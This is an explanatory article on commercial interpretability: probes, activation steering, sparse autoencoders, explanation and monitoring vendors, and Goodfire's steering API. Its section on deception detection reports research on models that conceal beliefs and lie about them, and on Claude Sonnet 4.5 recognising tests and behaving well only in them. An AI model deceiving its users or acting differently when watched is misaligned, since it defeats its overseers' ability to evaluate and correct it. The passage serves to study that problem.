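# Commercial applications of interpretability research

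## What interpretability is and what part of it can be sold

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how that produces its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the outputs are good enough, so developers can measure the model's behaviour but cannot learn how it works by reading the code. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal components and how they work together.

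Much of this research comes from universities and from teams inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since about 2024, companies have also tried to sell it as steering tools, monitors that need little compute, debugging platforms, training methods and tools for extracting scientific findings from models. Software that explains individual predictions is older, but most of it relates inputs to outputs without examining the network's internals. Evaluating the newer products requires some terms and formulas.

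### Activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model used as an example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the list has 1,600 numbers.

One entry seldom means anything by itself. Most of the work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, or a particular mixture of the numbers. A related idea, superposition, is that a network can hold more concepts than its lists have entries by using directions that are almost at right angles and so interfere only slightly. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024)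 describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team used only text to find it.

### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without influencing the thing they measure. For a yes-or-no property the formula is:

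p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer. The probe has a list of weights w of the same length, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The constant b sets how large that sum must be for the probe to detect the property. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the property is present. To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the texts with the property and low for the others.

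In a toy model with two activations per token, one token might have activations h = (0.8, 0.2), and a probe for anger might have weights w = (3, −1) and bias b = −1.5. The sum is 2.4 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, and sigmoid(0.7) is 0.67. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags this token. A real operator must also combine the scores of many tokens into one decision about a passage, such as by taking their mean or maximum. Running the probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed h.

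### Changing behaviour by steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining it:

h' = h + αv

The list v is the direction of the change, α (alpha) is its strength, and h' is the altered list that the remaining layers receive in place of h. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes one way to get v, which is to run two contrasting prompts, record the activations for each and subtract one set from the other. A similar method averages the activations over many examples on each side before subtracting.

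In the toy model, let v = (−1, 0) and α = 0.5. Then h' = (0.3, 0.2), the probe's sum becomes 0.9 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.8, and p falls from 0.67 to 0.31. This fall follows from the arithmetic alone. Only an experiment on the model's outputs can show whether it now writes less angry text.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods for detecting and steering concepts in two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Directions from linear probes were among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions.

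### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to name the concept before training a probe or choosing a steering direction from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It has an encoder, a decoder and a training objective:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + r

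loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The encoder multiplies the activations h by a learned table of weights E and adds a learned list of constants c. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f is much longer than h and holds one strength fᵢ for each feature. The decoder uses a second learned table D and constants r to turn f back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is its length. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ, averaged over many activations in training. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ (lambda).

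The penalty is needed because f has more entries than h, so the encoder could otherwise memorise its input, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains. The toy activation (0.8, 0.2) shows the trade-off. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constants r are zero. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce h exactly, with a penalty of 1.0 × λ. Dropping the weaker feature adds an error of 0.2² = 0.04 but reduces the penalty by 0.2 × λ, so it lowers the loss whenever λ is above 0.2.

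Researchers, or more often other language models, then look at the texts that activate each feature and write a label for it. The labelled set is called a feature dictionary. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the reconstructions from the team's three SAEs missed up to about 35% of the variation in the activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

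An SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Four things a customer might buy

| Purchase | What the customer receives | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|
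| Control of behaviour | A model that keeps to a tone or avoids a subject | Prompting, or fine-tuning (further training on examples) |
| Detection of events | An alert when, say, a user asks for help with a crime | A separate text classifier, or a second language model that grades the text (LLM-as-judge) |
| Diagnosis of faults | The cause of an error, such as an accidental pattern in the training data | Reading the data and the outputs |
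| Knowledge the model has learned | A candidate scientific finding, such as a marker of disease | Ordinary statistics on the same data |

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, a funding announcement from the best-funded company in this business, promises all four. A customer who wants control or detection doesn't need to understand the model and can use any method that works. With diagnosis and scientific knowledge, the customer is buying the explanation itself, so a wrong explanation is worthless, and harmful if the customer acts on it.

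### Who can buy, and who can reach the activations

Frontier developers have the most obvious use for these tools, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams. Other possible customers are companies that run language models in their products, and laboratories and hospitals that work with biological or medical models. Some people who never touch a model also want assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as parties that need some way to verify a developer's safeguards.

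Every formula above requires reading h, and steering also requires writing h' back in the middle of the computation. An ordinary customer of a closed model can do neither. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains that the provider usually runs the model on its own machines, and outsiders send a query and get back the output, sometimes with its probability. An outside vendor is therefore mostly limited to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, unless a developer or other owner gives it access. Wu and colleagues ran their benchmark on Gemma for this reason.

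This limit is looser than it used to be, because some open-weight models are now very large. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. Access to the internals of closed models requires a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give assessors non-public access typically do so on bespoke terms that the public rarely sees. They want auditors to have more access to model internals when an audit promises more assurance. If developers agreed, auditors might become a market for interpretability tools, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies as growing more restrictive.

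### The comparison with simpler methods

One question applies to every commercial case: does the product beat prompting, fine-tuning, a separate classifier or reading the outputs, at the same cost?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed nearly this rule in their own research. They looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and for well-built alternative methods to compare against. They chose detecting users' harmful intent, and tested the detectors on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Probes restricted to about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team has since given fundamental SAE research lower priority.

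*AxBench* adds methods from outside interpretability to the comparison. It covers 500 concepts, and its detection score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Linear probes scored 0.940, a language model reading the text 0.929, and a classifier that only counts words 0.914. SAE features scored 0.695 with their existing labels, and 0.917 when labelled examples were used to pick the best feature for each concept. On steering, which a language model graded from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, the fine-tuning methods between 0.615 and 0.741, and SAEs 0.165. The supervised methods needed 144 training examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, for a total of under a cent per concept.

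These are small models by the standards of 2026, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the SAE result. It used human-tagged posts from Stack Exchange forums to help choose and label features, which brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, but still short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing against prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable in a scientific comparison, but it doesn't matter to a customer.

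How useful an interpretability method appears depends a good deal on the quality of the method it is compared with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first got promising results from SAEs for finding poor data and spurious correlations, then matched them with simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reports that gains repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. A vendor has much less reason to search that hard for a strong baseline.

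### Detecting deception in a capable model

The safety-critical goals of interpretability concern failures that could do grave harm and that ordinary testing might miss. The central goal is to detect whether a highly capable model is deceiving its developers or users. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish some outcome. This definition excludes mere mistakes. It also excludes sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, because a developer can measure it in the outputs and probably reduce it with standard training. A strategically deceptive model might behave well in any test it can recognise.

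The commercial comparison fails here because reading the outputs may not work, which is the main argument for looking inside the model, and because there is no trusted set of examples on which to score the alternatives. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that a model told to play a liar may just be following the instruction, and that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired a reflex without aiming to mislead her.

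The field's most ambitious hope was to list every feature of a model and so guarantee that it would not deceive. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this a dream. Present feature dictionaries are nowhere near complete, and even finding a feature for deception would reveal little about whether a model lies, since, as Templeton and colleagues warn, a model can represent lying without doing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the Google DeepMind team has turned from complete reverse-engineering to narrower problems. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers, who had full access to the model but only a partial understanding of it, subtracted a steering vector for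 that recognition, and misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

Cooney and colleagues separate two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is a signal that helps auditors alongside other tools, and a commercial monitor needs little more than that. The strong hope is to state with high confidence what a model believes, for instance to be 95% confident that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Some results look encouraging. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo et al., 2025) reports probes that distinguish deceptive from honest arguments with over 90% accuracy in open models of up to 14 billion parameters. But those arguments defended wrong answers to factual questions, which is quite different from a model concealing its own goal.

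For a harder test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something. One silently assumes that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, and says it has no information about her gender when she asks. Two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where chance is 0.5. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

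## Explanation and monitoring software for machine learning, 2017 to 2026

Companies were selling explanations of machine-learning models several years before anyone offered probes or feature dictionaries. The models were mostly classifiers and scoring systems, such as those a bank uses to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The customer wanted to know why a particular applicant had scored badly. The best-known methods answer this by changing the model's inputs and recording the effect on its output, so a vendor doesn't need access to the model's activations.

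### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that a model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around a single case. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words deleted, runs the classifier on every copy and records the probabilities. It then fits a much simpler model, g, to those results by minimising:

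Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's output for an altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's approximation of it. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original email. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g, which limits the explanation to a few words. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation, and a word with a large positive coefficient raised the probability.

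*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) includes the well-known example of a classifier, built from 500 decision trees, that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. It classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Host" and "Posting", which happened to correlate with one of the two groups in this collection. The classifier would have failed on posts from anywhere else, and its test accuracy did not reflect this.

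Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each input a share of the prediction. Practitioners call these inputs features, a different use of the word from the activation patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds. The shares are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players:

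φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The model has n inputs, S is any group of them that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model receives only the inputs in S. The second bracket is therefore how much the prediction changes when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the formula average this change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

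A loan model with two inputs, the applicant's income and debt, might predict a 10% risk of default when given neither, 16% when given income alone, 22% when given debt alone and 34% when given both.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| Debt, then income | 34 − 22 = 12 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 9 | 15 |

Alone, income would add 6 points and debt would add 12. Their combination accounts for the other 6 points of the rise from 10% to 34%. The method splits those 6 evenly, so income contributes 9 points in total and debt 15.

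Lundberg and Lee proved that within their class of explanations only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the prediction. With 20 inputs there are over a million groups of inputs, so the software usually has to approximate the shares. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants, and the shares depend on which applicants it uses. The shares describe the model, not the borrower, so a share of 15 points for debt doesn't mean that paying off the debt would reduce the person's real risk by 15 points.

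### Where the demand came from

The American defence research agency DARPA made "explainable AI" a common label. From 2017 to 2021, its programme of that name paid research teams to build models that users could understand and trust to the right degree. The programme produced methods and publicity but few paying customers.

Credit law created a more direct need for explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a U.S. lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. A traditional scorecard adds up points for each answer on the form, so the lender can see where the applicant lost the most. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs has no such breakdown, but Shapley values can supply one. In the example above, debt would be the first reason and income the second.

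The lender has this problem only because it chose a complex model. Lundberg and Lee assume that the most accurate models are often hard for even experts to interpret. Cynthia Rudin disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that on tables of meaningful data a simple model often does about as well, and that lenders and courts should use models they can read. If she is right about a given loan book, the lender could switch to a simple model instead of using explanation software, and lose little accuracy.

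Bank supervision was another source of demand, but it has recently weakened. From 2011, American supervisors expected banks to validate their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" once, alongside comparison with other models, as a practical way to check a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate. Ongoing monitoring has its own subsection. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

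The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies plan to request information on how banks use such systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, which a separate law requires. Vendors can cite that requirement to lenders, but they have a weaker case than before when they tell a bank that its supervisor expects explanations.

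### Who used the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) studied how organisations used these tools through two sets of interviews. The first was about twenty conversations with technology and finance teams that did not yet use explanation tools. The second was with people at organisations that had some experience of using them, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. The interviewers asked why people wanted explanations, who received them and where the methods fell short.

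Most of the deployments served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few served the people the models affected, such as loan applicants. The sample was small and not random, and Fiddler Labs, which sold explanation software, led the first set of interviews. But Fiddler could use the law requiring lenders to explain credit refusals as a selling point, so it had little reason to want this result, which makes the result more believable.

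The finding also suggests why explanation software was hard to sell on its own. LIME and SHAP are free and open source, and an engineer can install either in minutes. Customers also need explanations only occasionally. Someone who discovers that a classifier depends on message headers can fix the data and does not need to buy the same discovery again.

### Two technical objections

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested saliency maps, which are pictures that mark the pixels an image classifier relied on. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the layers nearest the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients did, but a popular method called Guided Backpropagation kept producing almost the same picture, much as a program that only traces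 edges would.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) points out that strong signals from a network's lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomized, so even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. It also shows that uninformative maps can score well on the randomization test. These are good reasons not to rank methods by the test, but they don't justify using a method whose map hardly changes when the whole network is randomized.

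The second objection applies more directly to the software lenders bought. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most for the same prediction. Practitioners questioned for the study tended to settle these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

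Explanation methods can give different results for the loan model even when each correctly uses the same four predictions. A method that adds one input at a time to an empty model gives income 6 points. A method that removes one input at a time from the full model gives it 12, and the Shapley value is 9. With more than two inputs, the methods can also rank the inputs differently, which matters to a lender that needs the ranking to state its principal reasons.

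In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju offered a partial defence of explanation methods that disagree. They showed that eight common methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model around one case but define nearness and measure error differently. No single method can be best for every definition of nearness and every measure of error. On this view, explanations disagree because the methods measure different things, and users should decide what they want to measure before running the software. That is sensible advice for an engineer, who can also test an explanation by removing the words it flags and measuring the model's accuracy again. An applicant refused a loan cannot run such a test and receives whichever explanation the lender's software was set up to give.

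### What monitoring adds

Monitoring software runs continuously and alerts the operator when a model or its data changes. A lender has a particular need for it because defaults take months to appear, and until then it can't measure how accurate its recent predictions were. It can compare today's applicants with those in the training data. One common measure in credit is the population stability index:

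PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The population stability index measures how much the mix of applicants has changed since a model was trained. It divides applicants into bands and sums (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ) across them, where eᵢ is band i's share of the training data and aᵢ is its share now. Suppose 20% of applicants had high debt in the training data and 35% do today. The high-debt band adds 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084 and the other band adds 0.031, for a total of about 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, a total above 0.1 is worth checking and one above 0.25 means a serious change.

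Calculating this does not require understanding the model, but explanation can still help after an alarm because Shapley values show which inputs drove the change in the scores. That is roughly how vendors came to bundle explanation and monitoring.

Neither explanation software nor monitoring software suits applications built on language models well. A prompt may have thousands of words and the output is text, so there is no single output number to attribute to a short list of inputs. Vendors turned to tracing and evaluation. A trace records each step an application takes: the prompt, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called, the reply and the time each step took. An evaluation scores some of those steps. TruEra's "RAG Triad", for example, evaluates applications that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). It scores whether the documents are relevant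 to the question, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. A language model can do this scoring from the text alone, a method called LLM-as-judge. Monitors that read a model's activations are a different and much newer product.

### Five vendors

Fiddler and TruEra were the two companies in this group most closely tied to explanation. According to Parsers VC, an investor database, Fiddler was founded in 2018 and raised $10.2 million in 2019 and $32 million in 2021. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C* (2026) describes the company as an observability and security platform. In the industry, observability means collecting enough records from running software to find out what it is doing. Fiddler now wants to be the neutral "control plane" for systems that include autonomous agents. The Series C round brought its total funding to $100 million, according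 to Pulse 2.0's *Fiddler*.

TruEra was founded in 2019. Its founders described its product as monitoring, root-cause analysis and explainability, to which they had added language-model evaluation, first through a free library called TruLens. Their named customers included Standard Chartered, KBC and Zurich Insurance, which is consistent with regulated finance being the early market. The data company Snowflake agreed to buy the platform in May 2024 for an undisclosed price, VentureBeat reported in *Snowflake acquires TruEra to deliver LLM observability inside Data Cloud*. In its notice, Snowflake said it was buying the ability to evaluate and monitor language-model applications and other models in production. It used the word "explainability" only to describe the expertise of the people it was hiring. Snowflake has since bought a second company, Observe, partly to let customers monitor AI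 systems.

WhyLabs, another company founded in 2019, sold alerts for changing data and falling model performance, and later sold security tools. Apple acquired it in 2025 without announcing the deal. GeekWire reported in *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition* that the founders now work at Apple and that WhyLabs has ceased operations and released its platform as open source. On its site, WhyLabs still describes the free version as a way to detect drift and block security risks.

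Arthur has remained independent since 2018 under its co-founder Adam Wenchel, whom AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists as chief executive. It started by monitoring conventional models, including checking them for bias. Arthur's *Discover and Govern AI Agents Across Your Organization* describes a product that finds the AI agents a company is running, keeps an inventory of them and applies rules to their behaviour. The product covers agents the customer bought as well as those the customer built.

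Arize's sale was by far the largest with a published price. On August 13, 2026, Dynatrace (2026), which sells software for monitoring applications and servers, agreed to buy the company for $915 million, about $815 million in cash. It completed the purchase on October 1. When Arize (2026) announced the deal, its chief executive, Jason Lopatecki, recalled that its first investors had backed it before AI observability was "a budget line or even a real category". He now expects agents that repair software to use records of what other agents did.

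Dynatrace did not give Arize's revenue in the notice, but its forecast allows a rough estimate. It expects the deal to add about two percentage points to the fiscal-year growth of its own annual recurring revenue, which was $2.21 billion at the end of September. Two points would be a little over $40 million, making the price more than twenty times Arize's yearly subscription revenue. Dynatrace is paying mostly for growth it expects from agents. Mark Tomlinson of the payments company FreedomPay, a Dynatrace customer, told TechTarget that most home-made agents are untested and will not scale.

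### Did revenue move from explanation to monitoring?

People often describe revenue in this market as moving from explanation to monitoring, and then to tracing and evaluating language-model applications. All five vendors were private companies that did not have to publish revenue by product, so the evidence is what they advertised and what their buyers said they wanted.

The second move is well supported. Fiddler, Arthur, Arize and TruEra all rebuilt their products around language models or agents. When Dynatrace announced the largest deal, it listed evaluation, tracing, hallucination detection and output quality measurement, but did not mention explainability.

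The first move, from explanation to monitoring, is less certain. Arize, Arthur and WhyLabs sold monitoring from the beginning, so they had no large explanation business to leave. TruEra's founders still listed explainability among their features on the day they sold the company. It seems more likely that explanation never earned much by itself and became one function of a monitoring subscription. That would make sense because free tools were available and the work was only occasional, but outsiders cannot confirm it without revenue figures.

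## Steering a model by its features as a product

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its features, whereas explanation and monitoring software leaves the model as it is. In 2024 Anthropic let the public try a model in which it had strengthened one feature, which changed the model's answers. By the end of that year Goodfire was selling access to the same technique, offering customers direct control of a model's behaviour, such as its tone or the subjects it avoids.

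### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest of the three sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They ranked passages of text by how strongly each activated the feature, and nearly all the top passages mentioned the bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored about 1,000 activations from 0 (unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the label well, while weak ones often came from text about similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. The feature was also more active on average than any other on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, in several languages.

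This shows what the feature responds to. To find out whether it also affects what the model writes, the team clamped it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value α whatever the text is about. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure: rebuild the activations from the features with the new strength, then add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. In the notation used earlier, this reduces to:

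h' = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

In the toy model, suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 0.8. Clamping the strength to 2 adds 1.2 to the first number, so (0.8, 0.2) becomes (2.0, 0.2). If the feature had been inactive, clamping would have added the full 2. Clamping therefore changes the activations most on text unrelated to the feature's concept.

Setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value made Claude identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features changed how the model handled code. A feature for programming errors, at three times its maximum, made the model invent an error message for a correct program. With a feature for addition turned up, the model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 added them, and gave the answer 3. These results are better evidence of control than the bridge result, because the model's whole account of the program changed.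 But the team chose these features partly because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how well steering with a typical feature would work.

In the same week, Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge when asked for a love story. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", as he reported in a post also called *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

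Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it, and called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the activations. The effect on the answers was much less precise, because the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge even when it was irrelevant. A travel company might want a chatbot that mentions the bridge to people visiting San Francisco, but not to a customer asking for a refund.

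### How Ember worked

Goodfire began with a standalone chat page, described in its *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, where visitors could steer the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B. On December 23, 2024, it launched Ember, which it called the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Customers' software could send requests to models running on Goodfire's machines. Ember served two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had trained one SAE for each, on layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model.

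A customer created a "variant", which was the ordinary model plus a list of feature edits, and sent it prompts in the same format that OpenAI's models accept. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for a venture-capital firm, describes three ways to find features. A customer could search the feature labels. They could also supply pairs of sample chats, one wanted and one unwanted, and get back the features that best distinguished them. The third way, Auto Steer, required only a short description of the desired behaviour.

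*Mind the coherence gap*, an outside user's test of Auto Steer, sets out what happened after someone typed a request such as "be funny":

1. Auto Steer generated example texts that did and did not show the behaviour.
2. It looked in the feature dictionary for features that distinguished the two groups.
3. It optimised the strength of each chosen feature.
4. It returned a short list of features and values, which the customer could apply to a variant.

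This is similar to the older method of subtracting one set of activations from another, except that the result must be a combination of a few labelled features. The customer can read the list of features to see what changed, which is not possible with an unlabelled steering vector.

Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* describes two modes for customers who wanted to set features by hand. Pinning held a feature at a fixed value, as Anthropic had done with the bridge feature. Nudging, the default, amplified a feature where it was already present. That should make the model less likely to bring up a concept where it is irrelevant, but it also makes nudging weaker at introducing a new one.

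The effects of steering can be hard to predict. In one of Goodfire's own examples, a user set features for celebrities to negative values to stop a model from discussing real people. Contrary Research reports that the model then described Brad Pitt as "a human who designs and creates things". A business that wanted the model to decline such questions would have received a vague and misleading answer instead.

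### Who used it, and what replaced it

Goodfire named three early users: the Japanese internet company Rakuten, and Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI models for safety problems. Contrary Research reports that more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024. Neither gives the number of paying customers or total usage. In its launch post, Goodfire said its partners were using Ember to steer models by activating features to improve scores on safety benchmarks. They were also using it for work other than steering, such as looking for scientific knowledge in specialised models and investigating how models handle personal information.

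The prices and rate limit suggest that the product was more a research tool than a service for large applications. Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for the 8B model and $1.90 for the 70B model, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer using the 70B model continuously at that limit would have paid about $137 a day, or $50,000 a year. The published limit was probably too low for a popular chatbot, though Goodfire may have negotiated higher limits with some customers.

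People could also try the technique for free. Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability research, lets visitors steer open models with published SAEs. *Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to build a similar demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B, recommends Neuronpedia as the best place to start. Goodfire added to this competition by releasing Ember's SAEs.

By April 2025 Goodfire was using the name Ember for more than its Llama service. Its *Announcing our $50M Series A* describes Ember as a "universal, model-agnostic platform", and a note added to the launch post that month describes the Llama service as an early application. In May the company released Paint With Ember, which applied feature steering to an image generator. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains that users create and edit pictures by changing the model's activations directly.

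Goodfire has since deprecated the original API, which software companies usually do before withdrawing a product. API Evangelist's *Goodfire* (2026), a third-party profile, still lists the API but describes the company as consolidating its work into Silico, a later platform for finding faults in models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers access to Silico on request and advertises understanding and debugging first. Silico may still include steering, but Goodfire no longer presents it as the main reason to buy.

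### The contest with prompting

AxBench, the benchmark that placed SAE steering far behind prompting, comes close to testing the Golden Gate trick. A model receives an ordinary instruction and must work a given concept into its reply. A second language model grades the reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (a), whether it follows the instruction (b) and whether it is fluent (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

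score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero, so a fluent reply that keeps mentioning bridges but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, using half of the ten instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
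|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The scores are averages over the two layers tested in each model. Prompting improved by half on the larger model, while SAE steering barely changed. Two small models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that steering catches up with prompting as models grow.

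The benchmark favored SAEs in one respect. Wu and colleagues drew its concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it, while a customer's request might have none. But many of those labels were poor, often describing particular words when the feature represented something more abstract, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the low score. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept, rather than by their labels, made steering slightly worse.

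ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, steered models much better than SAEs did, though it also adds a single direction to the activations. Its training adjusts that direction to make the model produce the desired text, whereas an SAE's training does not reward a useful effect on the output. Customers who can supply examples therefore have a reason to train the direction they need instead of using a dictionary of millions of features.

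### Side effects

Five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic published tests of how steering affected the rest of the model. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Anthropic measured general ability with MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions. Accuracy stayed close to normal for all 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell steeply outside that range.

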